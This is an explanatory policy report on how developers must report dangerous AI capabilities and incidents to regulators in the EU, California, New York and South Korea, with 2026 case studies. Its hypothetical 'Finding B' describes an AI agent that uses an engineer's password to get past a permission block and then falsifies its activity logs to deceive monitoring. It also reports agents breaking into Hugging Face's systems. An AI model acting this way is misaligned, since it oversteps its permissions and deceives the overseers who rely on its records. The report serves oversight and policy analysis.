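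MSIT's grace period for investigations and fines may have ended by March 2027, but Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives no end date.

### Becoming aware, discovering and determining

Under the EU Code, the reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, so it cannot delay the first report until it knows why the model acted as it did.

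A developer can still learn of an incident late. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent from a software firm, and on 1 March the agent disables the hospital's records. The developer of the underlying model learns only on 20 March that the agent was running on its model, so its reporting period starts that day. But signatories commit to checking police and media reports, social media and incident databases, which makes it harder for them to delay finding out by not looking.

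California's reporting period starts on "discovering the critical safety incident", a phrase that SB 53 does not define. If someone has been injured, the incident is usually obvious. In a case of deception, a company could argue that it has discovered no incident until it has established both the deception and the increased risk, an argument in line with Arnold and Llerena's objection to the clause. City & State also interprets the law as covering only incidents that have definitively taken place, although a news report is weak authority on how a court would read the statute. On the opposing reading, a company discovers an incident when it finds the event, even if it needs longer to classify it.

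In New York, the 72 hours run from the company's determination that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, even if nobody there has drawn that conclusion. The second starting point prevents the company from choosing the date, which it could do if the deadline ran only from its own determination. Counting from the earlier date is safer for the company. Because the statute joins the two starting points with "or", a company might claim the later one, but that reading would make the reasonable-belief clause nearly pointless, since such facts almost always come before a determination.

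Korea's draft, like the EU Code, counts the deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident, but it lacks the Code's guidance on suspicion. BSA complains that companies cannot tell whether the 24 hours would begin when they first suspect an incident, reasonably believe one has occurred, or confirm it. BSA wants the duty to report to apply only once a company has confirmed the incident.

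A pattern of small events may never start a reporting deadline. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues (2026), which found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the threshold. If a model slightly misleads its monitors 20 times, the company may never count as having discovered an incident.

### Finding B in March 2027

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer notices the first signs of Finding B. An AI agent that its engineers use has altered the records of its own activity. The company's investigation ends on Thursday 11 March and concludes that the model deceived the monitoring system. The dates below rest on these assumptions:

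- The company has signed the EU Code and sells a similar model in all four places.
- The deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident in both US states. It puts nobody in imminent danger.
- It is not an incident in the EU or Korea, because it harmed nobody. The AI Office receives an updated Model Report, on the view that the deception was a near miss, and MSIT receives a submission about a new risk.
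- The company completes the Model Report update on Thursday 8 April, four weeks after the investigation. The Code gives no figure, so this is a guess at what is reasonable.
- The one-month period in Korea's guidelines still applies, and the company follows it.
- All dates are California dates, the day of the clock start does not count as a day, and a deadline at a weekend does not move to Monday.

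| Recipient | Latest date if the clock starts on 1 March | Latest date if the clock starts on 11 March |
|---|---|---|
| DFS | 4 March | 14 March |
| Cal OES | 16 March | 26 March |
| MSIT | 1 April | 11 April |
| AI Office | 15 April | 15 April |

The AI Office's date is the same in both columns because it depends on when the company finishes the update.

A company that uses all the time available would count its deadlines from different days. If the altered records support a reasonable belief on 1 March, the company must report to DFS by 4 March, whatever the investigation finds. It can still argue that it does not discover the incident, as California uses the term, until 11 March. On that basis, the latest lawful dates are 4 March for DFS, 26 March for Cal OES, 11 April for MSIT and 15 April for the AI Office, 42 days from first to last. Because the investigation delays California's report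 by ten days but not New York's, the two states learn of the incident 22 days apart instead of 12, even though they define an incident the same way.

Small changes in the facts would change this order. If the model had also copied out its own weights, the Code would class the event as a serious cybersecurity breach and allow five days. The AI Office would then learn of the finding by 6 March, making it second instead of last. If Korea had adopted the draft notice and MSIT treated the deception as an incident, the ministry would be first, on 2 March.

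The company's view of the risk matters even more for New York. If the company reasonably concludes that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, both states have to wait for the next internal-use summary, which would arrive on 31 March if the company sends summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. Cal OES would then learn of the finding five days later than under the timetable above, and DFS 27 days later.

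### Finding A: dates that depend on a launch

For Finding A, suppose the company runs its test on the same days in March and plans to release the model in all four places on Thursday 1 July 2027. The company treats testing as internal use, so the result goes into the first-quarter summaries. On the day of release, it determines that Korea's duties apply to the model.

Cal OES and DFS then learn of the finding by 31 March. The AI Office receives the Model Report by 1 July, or by 22 July if it accepts the maximum delay and the company sends an interim report. The company's documents reach MSIT by 1 October, three months after the determination and 184 days after the Cal OES and DFS deadline.

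Only the March date does not depend on the launch. If the company postpones the release until September, the EU and Korean dates move with it. If the company decides that testing is not internal use, it does not have to tell any government about the finding before 1 July, 112 days after the test ended.

The AI Office might get an earlier hint from an update to the company's Framework. If the test result undermines the Framework, the company must reassess it and send the AI Office any update within five business days of confirming that update. An official could learn from the update that the company expects a more dangerous model without learning what the test found.

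### Speed against accuracy

In the timeline for Finding B, the AI Office reads about the deception 35 days after the investigation ends. By then the company has probably decided whether to keep using the model and how to repair its monitoring. The AI Office can question those decisions but can no longer influence them before they take effect. An earlier report would also have let it ask sooner whether the similar model on sale in Europe behaves the same way.

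Evidence also deteriorates. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* warns that information about the lead-up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company learns of the incident. In Finding B, the model has altered some of the records. Signatories keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this helps a late investigator only if the company wrote down the right things at the time.

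An early report, on the other hand, may be mistaken. On 4 March, the developer in this example is still a week from finishing its investigation. It may not yet be able to tell deliberate deception from a fault in the logging software, so DFS could spend days on a false alarm.

BSA makes the fullest case for longer periods, on behalf of companies that would have to meet them. It argues that short deadlines and vague definitions lead companies to report too much, so officials must pick out the real threats from many minor errors. It also argues that staff would be writing about an incident when they should be containing it, and that companies might assess fewer risks to avoid having to report them. BSA wants Korea to move closer to the periods in the EU and California. Its comparison omits New York's 72-hour period, which is much closer to the Korean proposal.

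These objections apply more strongly to Korea's last report than to its first. In the 24-hour report, the company would announce that an incident has occurred. In the last report, due 15 days later, it must explain the cause, measure the damage, describe how it removed the remaining danger and set out a plan to prevent a repetition. If Finding B counted as an incident and the company filed its first report on 2 March, the last report would be due on 17 March, six days after the investigation ended. The EU Code avoids this problem by allowing 60 days after the incident is over.

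Staged reports give a government an early warning and, later, a reliable explanation. New York requires a report within three days but no second report, so DFS might never receive a correction to the first. California allows time for a better first report, but Cal OES gets no early warning.

BSA's proposal to count the deadline from confirmation would reduce false alarms, but the deadline would then depend on how quickly the company investigates. A developer that took ten weeks instead of ten days to investigate Finding B would still be on time.

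## What does each report say, and why may the reports differ?

The EU's incident report covers far more than California's or New York's. A company explains on the EU form what happened, why, and what it will do about it, while on the state forms it gives a date, a legal reason for reporting and a short description. So officials in Brussels and Sacramento could read accurate reports on the same event and still know very different things about it.

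### The required contents

Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full text of the EU code. It lists nine items for a report on a serious incident:

1. the start and end dates, or the best approximation;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available on the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
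7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed;
9. any connected patterns found in monitoring after release, such as data on near misses.

The first report covers items 1 to 7, with more detail for more severe incidents.

The European Commission published a template with matching fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting (MLex, 2025). The template makes the headings consistent, but a company could still write one sentence or ten pages on the chain of events.

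California's statute requires the report form to cover four items: the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's law requires the same four. Neither list includes harm, cause or remedy. Both lists are minimums, so Cal OES and DFS could add questions, and a company could volunteer more than the form requires.

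South Korea has no comparable list in force. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says the statute gives little detail on the scope of its obligations. If the ministry adopts its draft notice, a company would have to explain the cause and remedy in the last of its three incident reports. Korea's required contents would then be closer to the EU's than to those of the two US states.

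The documents on risk differ even more. In a Model Report, a company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The US statutes do not specify what an internal-use summary must contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers have significant discretion over the summary's contents, especially under these two laws.

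### Finding B on two forms

Finding B, in which a model deceives its developer's monitoring, shows what the shorter form leaves out. The EU does not require an incident report on this finding, because the deception harmed nobody. Suppose the company sends one voluntarily, completes both the EU and California forms on Friday 12 March 2027, the day after its investigation ends, and includes all nine EU items at once. Any differences between the reports then come from the forms rather than from what the company knew.

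The following details are invented to make the comparison concrete. The AI agent writes and tests code for the company's engineers. On 26 February, a permission limit blocked one of its tasks. The agent used an engineer's stored password to get around the limit, then replaced the log entries that would have revealed this. An engineer noticed the altered log on 1 March.

| Item | EU form | California form |
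|---|---|---|
| Date | 26 February to 1 March 2027 | 26 February 2027 |
| Harm and victims | None found | No field |
| Description or chain of events | Blocked task, use of the password, false log entries, discovery by an engineer | An AI agent falsified its activity log to hide unauthorised access |
| Model | Name and version | No field |
| Evidence | Server backups that preserve the original entries | No field |
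| Response | The company suspended the agent on 2 March and will move its logs to a server that agents cannot edit | No field |
| Recommendation | Ask other developers whether their agents can edit their own logs | No field |
| Root cause | Training rewarded finished tasks, and the monitoring relied on a log that the agent could edit | No field |
| Near misses | Two failed attempts to edit logs in January | No field |
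| Reason for reporting | No field | Deception of the developer in ordinary use, showing materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Internal use | No field | Yes |

Cal OES would learn that a model had deceived its developer, but not that the model had tried twice before or that the company's monitoring had a basic flaw. The earlier attempts, in January, matter most because a single falsified log might be a freak event, while three attempts in two months suggest a tendency. The company might describe the January attempts in its next internal-use summary, but neither state's law expressly requires it to.

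The report to the AI Office would leave out less, but it would lack one important judgement. To report Finding B in California, the company has to say that the event demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU form has no field for such an overall judgement.

If the company did not volunteer an incident report, the AI Office would read about Finding B in the updated Model Report on the similar model sold in Europe. The update would include a new risk assessment and a changelog explaining what changed and why. It might also include the agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of what it did. The Code requires trajectories that materially help to explain a risk, but this requirement appears in a passage about evaluations, so the company could argue that it doesn't cover a record from ordinary use.

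### Which differences matter

Two reports can differ without either being wrong if both could be true of the same event, given what each form covers and what the company knew when it wrote each report.

The reports may give different dates because the EU form takes a date range and California's takes a single date, which a company might understand as the day the agent acted or the day someone noticed. The Commission's separate form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), avoids this confusion with separate fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company realised it was reportable. That form also marks each report as initial, follow-up or final. The general-purpose template lacks this marking, so an official comparing two accounts may not be able to tell whether a difference is an update or a contradiction.

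The number of reports can differ too. The Code lets a company include several similar incidents in its report on the first, provided it meets the first incident's deadlines. A company with three similar incidents of falsified logs could therefore file one report in the EU and three in California.

Even the word "deception" has different meanings. In the glossary that Zacherl reproduces, it covers behaviour that "systematically" creates false beliefs in others, including deliberate underperformance by a model that detects it is being tested. California's clause does not require deception to be systematic, but it excludes deception during evaluations designed to provoke it. A company could reasonably call a single falsified log deception in its California report but not in its EU report. The different labels do no harm if both reports describe what the agent did.

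But differences over severity, cause or containment can mislead officials. Suppose that after 11 March the company tells the AI Office that its agent hid unauthorised access, but tells DFS that the logging software failed. DFS would have no reason to ask about the company's other agents. Or suppose the company writes in one report that it suspended the agent, and in another that the agent is still working under closer supervision. One group of officials would then believe the danger was over when it was not.

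Two reports can both be true even if they seem to contradict each other. The company might tell Cal OES that catastrophic risk had materially increased and tell the AI Office that the risk remained acceptable. A risk can rise and still stay below the company's limit, particularly after the company repairs its monitoring. But the Model Report must then describe the increase. If it says the deception made no difference to the risk, the two reports conflict.

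An accurate report can also become misleading as the company learns more. If the company honestly tells DFS on 4 March that it suspects a logging fault, it does not have to correct that guess when it finds out a week later that it was wrong. Its follow-up reports under the Code could give Brussels the right explanation while DFS still has the wrong one.

### Why a company might tell one government less

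A company's lawyers have good reason to keep a US report short. In both states, a large developer can be penalized for not following its own safety framework, and a frank account of the cause could help the Attorney General prove that it didn't. Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but SB 53 offers no such assurance. Both US statutes exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but does not by itself prevent their use in a lawsuit.

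New York's law also lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, interpret Hochul's changes as letting companies qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled. They wrote before the legislature settled the final text, which still lets developers argue that others were responsible. The clause does not permit false reports, but it gives a company a reason to emphasise a contractor's mistake in New York even when its root cause analysis for the EU emphasises its own training methods.

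Trade secrets are a weaker reason for leaving information out of these reports than they may seem. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from published documents, but the provision does not mention confidential reports to Cal OES. In the EU, trade secrets are not grounds for redacting the Model Report sent to the AI Office, although a company may remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary. A company hardly needs a right to redact the California form, because it can leave the secret out of a short statement.

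Secrecy can also have a safety purpose. Delaney and colleagues recommend putting information about safeguards against malicious employees in a confidential annex for regulators, since publishing it could show such an employee how to get past the safeguards. Similarly, a detailed account of how the agent fooled the monitoring in Finding B would help the AI Office assess the repair, but publishing it would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the trick.

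### What US secrecy and export rules cover

US law can stop a company from sending some technical details abroad, but it does not ban all discussion of weapons or cyberattacks with foreign governments.

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows US officials to classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. A company's own test results are therefore not normally classified, however alarming they are, but they could be if the company ran the test for a federal agency or used classified material.

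Work under a federal contract could also limit what California learns. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract barred the developer from disclosing a test result, the developer might not have to report it to Cal OES.

Nuclear weapons are an exception to the general rule on classification. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, including data the government did not produce, unless the government has declassified it. If a model wrote out a restricted design detail during a test, the company could not lawfully send that output to Brussels without authorisation. It probably could not send it to Sacramento either, because the restriction also applies within the United States. Courts have not settled whether the government can constitutionally restrict ideas that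 private people work out for themselves. In 1979, the government won a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

Export rules distinguish more sharply between the four offices. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Sending controlled technology out of the country is an export, even to a friendly government. A filing to Brussels or Seoul might therefore need a licence when an identical filing to Sacramento does not. The controls cover certain information on producing dangerous pathogens and toxic chemicals, and on developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to extract data or change how programs run. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations separately cover technical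 data on military items. Both sets of rules generally exclude information that a company has lawfully published.

Finding B would cause little difficulty, because a description of an agent editing its own log would probably contain no controlled technology. Finding A is harder to report. The company could state that its model had written working attacks on unknown software flaws, and how often it succeeded, without including attack code. But the Model Report requires random samples of outputs from each relevant evaluation, and here those outputs could be the attacks themselves.

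The Commerce Department's rules on intrusion software exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Both exemptions cover exchanges with people responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. The AI Office does not normally fix software, so a report to it may not qualify. A licence exception for cybersecurity items, which covers most destinations, might still permit the transfer. A company would have to check the material, recipient and intended use before relying on that exception.

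The Code permits redactions to the Model Report only where national security laws that apply to the company require them. It does not specify whether export rules, which serve national security among other purposes, count as such laws. It is also unclear whether a law "requires" a redaction if the company could apply for an export licence instead.

The Code permits redactions in incident reports only when they are needed to comply with other EU law, and it does not mention the laws of other countries. A US developer with restricted weapons data in its report might have to choose between following the voluntary Code and obeying US law, which carries criminal penalties. It would presumably leave the data out. If it said so, officials in Brussels would at least know that something was missing.

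### Penalties for false statements

The three Western laws give a company a strong reason not to tell governments incompatible stories.

| Law | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53, California | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the company's framework | $1 million per violation |
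| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | The same kinds of statement as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The EU's maximum fine is by far the largest for a big company. A provider with annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The rule on misleading information, in Article 101 of the AI Act, appears alongside the duty to answer the Commission's formal requests for information, so it may not cover a misleading report that a company sends unprompted. Such a report could still breach the reporting duty in Article 55, which carries the same maximum. Article 101 would clearly cover a misleading answer to a formal follow-up request from the Commission.

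The US rules exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects the honest guess about a logging fault on 4 March, but it would not protect a company that repeated the same explanation after its investigation had disproved it. The rules also apply only to statements about particular subjects, so an error about the date of an incident might not violate them.

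Both US rules apply regardless of who receives the statement. Read literally, California's covers a misleading account of catastrophic risk in a report to the AI Office or MSIT, so the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty over that report. It is unclear whether a court would apply the statute that far, but a cautious company would avoid the risk.

South Korea offers less protection against false filings. BKL, a Korean law firm, gives three examples of breaches that could lead to fines under the draft enforcement decree: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative and disobeying a corrective order. A false filing is not among them, although the list may be incomplete. MSIT might be able to fine a company for a false filing only if the company refused an order to correct it.

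### Comparison and published system cards

A penalty deters only if someone might notice the contradiction. Each office can compare a confidential report with what the company has published. Comparing it with another confidential report is harder, because the office must first obtain that report. If a customer sued over a later incident, a judge might also order the company to hand over the reports it sent to all four governments, and any unexplained conflict between them would damage its defence.

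Developers already publish system cards, usually when they release a model. A system card describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and can serve as a common reference. California accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information, and New York will do the same. In the EU, a signatory can give the AI Office its Model Report through a public link, so a sufficiently complete published document could serve all three governments.

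A company that has published a test result has little to gain from describing it differently in private. The export rules also don't apply to a published result, so the company can send the same text to Seoul or Brussels. If it redacts something from the published version, both US laws require it to describe the type of redaction and the reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full text for five years. An official can then see that information is missing and ask for it.

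System cards work best for findings like A, which come from tests before release. Finding B arose during internal use, perhaps months after the latest card was published, and the company might never release the model involved. Officials would then have no public account to check the confidential reports against.

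## Who was told about the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra?

Two cases in 2026 closely resembled Finding A, in which a test shows that an unreleased model can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and kept it from the general public because of its hacking ability. OpenAI began to suspect in August that GPT-6 Astra was similarly dangerous, four weeks before releasing it. Both companies told the US federal government early, though no law required them to. The European Union has a reporting law, but it negotiated for months before its cybersecurity agency could test a Mythos model.

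Officials can learn about a capability from a briefing, their own tests of the model, or a written report. Press coverage of these two cases is almost entirely about briefings and tests. Reports to Cal OES and the AI Office are generally confidential, so a company may have filed one without the public knowing, but a duty to file doesn't prove that it did.

### Mythos Preview before its launch

Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks of testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. ITPro reports that the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system.

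Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and repair flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. An Anthropic official said in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that the company had briefed senior US officials on the model's full capabilities, in both attack and defence, before any external release. The company's contacts included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect US networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. The official called early contact with government "a priority from the start" and cited no law, so the briefing appears to have been voluntary.

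Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* and The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI* give the same account. Both also got it from Anthropic, so the three articles count as one source. A meeting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell convened on the day Anthropic disclosed the model offers some indirect support. The timing is easier to explain if they had advance notice, although they could have arranged the meeting within hours.

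The briefing took place even though Anthropic was challenging the Pentagon in court for declaring it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had made that decision after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

By mid-April, after the launch, CAISI was testing Mythos's hacking skills, and three congressional committees had held or requested briefings within a week, according to The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*. On 14 April the White House budget office emailed Cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards so that they could use Mythos, but it did not promise them access or give a date.

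The UK government's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview before the launch, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, a Romanian report that draws on the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on model providers in the UK to report even serious incidents, so Anthropic almost certainly gave this access voluntarily. OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and the British institute as voluntary, and Anthropic's tests with both bodies may have rested on similar agreements.

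It is unclear whether Anthropic told the US or the UK government first. If giving the model to a foreign institute counts as an external release, the US briefing came earlier. But the Anthropic official may have been referring only to the launch of Project Glasswing.

On 1 June the British institute was still the only body outside the United States known to have access, which left out South Korea and Japan. Anthropic could still have briefed either government without giving it the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he was interested in offering Mythos to governments allied with the United States. On 2 June the company extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists their industries but no foreign government.

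### The EU's wait for a Mythos model

The EU had no access to Mythos Preview when the model launched. Commission officials met with Anthropic several times, and in late May the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

ENISA had permission in principle to use the model but did not yet have working access. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that on 23 July the Commission was still negotiating how to run the tests without endangering essential infrastructure or letting Anthropic obtain sensitive information. One question was how far Anthropic could see into European systems while ENISA used the model.

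US export controls made the talks harder. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, for vetted organisations, and Fable 5, a more restricted version for the public, both successors built on the same underlying model. On 12 June the US government ordered export controls on both, and Anthropic disabled the models for all users. Two weeks later the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) explains that the government later eased the controls further, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain. These binding controls restricted who could examine the models but did not require Anthropic to inform anyone.

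The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The reported length of the delay depends on the starting point. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives five months, which fits the time since the April announcement. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three months since Mythos 5 was released to selected partners.

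ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September for verified organisations. The British institute, which had early access to a previous model, did not receive it either, Business Standard reported, citing a person familiar with the matter.

BDM says ENISA got access under Article 55 of the AI Act but gives no source. Article 55 sets out what providers must do. The Commission's power to demand access to a model comes from Article 92, and it could not use that power before 2 August. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped in the final weeks, but the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and on that evidence ENISA's access was negotiated.

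ENISA is also a different body from the AI Office, so its access does not show whether Anthropic had sent the AI Office a Model Report.

### Astra from suspicion to confirmation

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

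- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The first condition is a more demanding version of Finding A.

OpenAI told the public about Astra's cyber capabilities on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The US administration knew by about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government that it planned to postpone the launch. The official did not mention test results or say what else OpenAI had disclosed.

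The official did not say when the contact took place either. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, so the administration could not have known of it a full day before the public did. It might have known about the tests earlier, because OpenAI had run them over the preceding few days.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to work with unnamed "relevant government agencies" on testing Astra. On 18 August, when it was still saying only that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI gave an interim account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That account covers paused training and stricter monitoring but does not mention notifying any government.

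On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026) and published much of its evidence. During a test on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI was disclosing the two flaws to V8's maintainers, but it named no government it had informed. The same day, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would be able to use Astra's full power.

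The US government had also examined Astra before its release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed this and stressed that the company was not required to take part. The review took place under a voluntary federal framework that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House has not published the framework.

The dates of the review would show whether officials had Astra before the public knew about its abilities. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. A 30-day review ending that day would have started on 4 August, before the company's first public statement, but a shorter one could have started after the statement. Axios reported on 7 August that officials had briefed selected companies that week on a framework for reviewing models before release. If officials reviewed Astra under that framework, a review beginning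 in the first days of August would have been among its earliest uses.

OpenAI's voluntary agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute provided a channel for sharing Astra with the British government. The company did not say in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September whether it had used that channel.

The EU fared better with OpenAI than with Anthropic. BDM reports that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models and, by 11 September, was testing Astra alongside Mythos 5. It does not say on what basis ENISA tested Astra or when the tests began, so ENISA may have received the model before its release or up to eight days after.

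### Did reporting laws bring earlier knowledge?

The table lists the known contacts with governments. "Reporting law" means a law in force in 2026 that requires developers to report on their models' dangers.

| Recipient | Reporting law? | What it received | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior US federal officials | No | Briefing on Mythos Preview | Before the launch on 7 April | Company's choice |
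| UK AI Security Institute | No | Mythos Preview, for testing | Before the launch on 7 April | Voluntary, on unknown terms |
| CAISI, United States | No | Mythos Preview, for testing | By mid-April | Not stated |
| US administration | No | Notice of the delay to Astra | By about 7 August | Company's choice |
| US administration | No | Astra, for review | Before the release on 3 September | Voluntary federal framework |
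| ENISA, European Union | Yes | Mythos 5, for testing | Confirmed on 10 September | Negotiation with the company |
| ENISA, European Union | Yes | Astra, for testing | By 11 September | Not stated |

There is no evidence that a reporting duty prompted any of the contacts in the table. Two governments without a reporting law knew about Mythos's capabilities in detail before the launch, while the EU's agency tested only a successor, five months later. With Astra, the earliest known contact was again with the US government. Nobody has published the date of the EU's first contact, so it may have been earlier than the table shows.

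This does not show that a reporting law makes a government learn later. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and the US government can restrict their exports, so they have reasons to inform it whatever the law requires. The UK has an institute that specialises in testing advanced models. The EU would probably have had to negotiate for access to Mythos even without the AI Act.

The laws also had little chance to help, because companies normally report findings of this kind to the AI Office only when they are about to put the model on the market. It is uncertain whether Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview reached the EU market. Most of the April partners the company named were American, and it did not list the 15 or more countries that joined in June.

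If both companies send Cal OES their internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the agency could have learned about Mythos Preview under California's law before the model's launch, but about Astra only after its release. A summary sent on 31 March could have described Mythos Preview a week before its launch, provided that Anthropic had already assessed the risks of using the model internally. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra in August, so the next summary would have been due on 30 September, 27 days after the release. The published accounts of the federal briefings do not mention Cal OES.

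OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. If OpenAI used the card as the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires, the state received that report at the same time as everyone else.

ENISA's access to the models seems to have depended more on the companies' own decisions and the terms they negotiated than on the AI Act. The Act applied to both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models while it was still waiting for Anthropic's. US export controls explain part of the difference, but ENISA had no access to Mythos in April or May either, before those controls existed.

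It is harder to establish whether one government learned more than another, because a briefing and a test provide different kinds of knowledge. The officials Anthropic briefed before 7 April heard about the model's full capabilities, but they had to rely on the company's account unless their own agency could test it. ENISA started much later and with a different model, Mythos 5, but it could check for itself what that model could do.

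## Who was told about the break-ins by AI agents in 2026?

AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered or misused other organisations' systems in at least five publicly known cases in 2026. The company involved told the European Commission about at least three of them. In one case, an agent entered an Australian government website, and the government learned of it more than two months later. It is unknown whether Cal OES in California or MSIT in South Korea received a report on any of the five.

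Most of these events resemble Finding C, in which a model under test enters another company's computers. Here too, it is debatable whether the law required a report on each event.

### Hugging Face: the victim reported first

Over a weekend in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which contained the attack on its own. Hugging Face said in a security disclosure on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, which does not name the agency. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So the first officials to learn of the break-in heard about it from the victim, which could not tell them which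 company's AI was responsible.

OpenAI needed several more days to connect the attack to its own tests. Its technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery to 20 July. OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

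Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, but declined to describe what the two sides had discussed, according to Swissinfo. A week later, another official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. If so, OpenAI's notice arrived by 21 July, about a day after the company discovered its incident. This is weaker evidence than a dated document, because the official was unnamed and was talking about two companies at once. But even a notice sent on 23 July would have met the five-day limit that the EU's Code of Practice sets for serious cybersecurity breaches.

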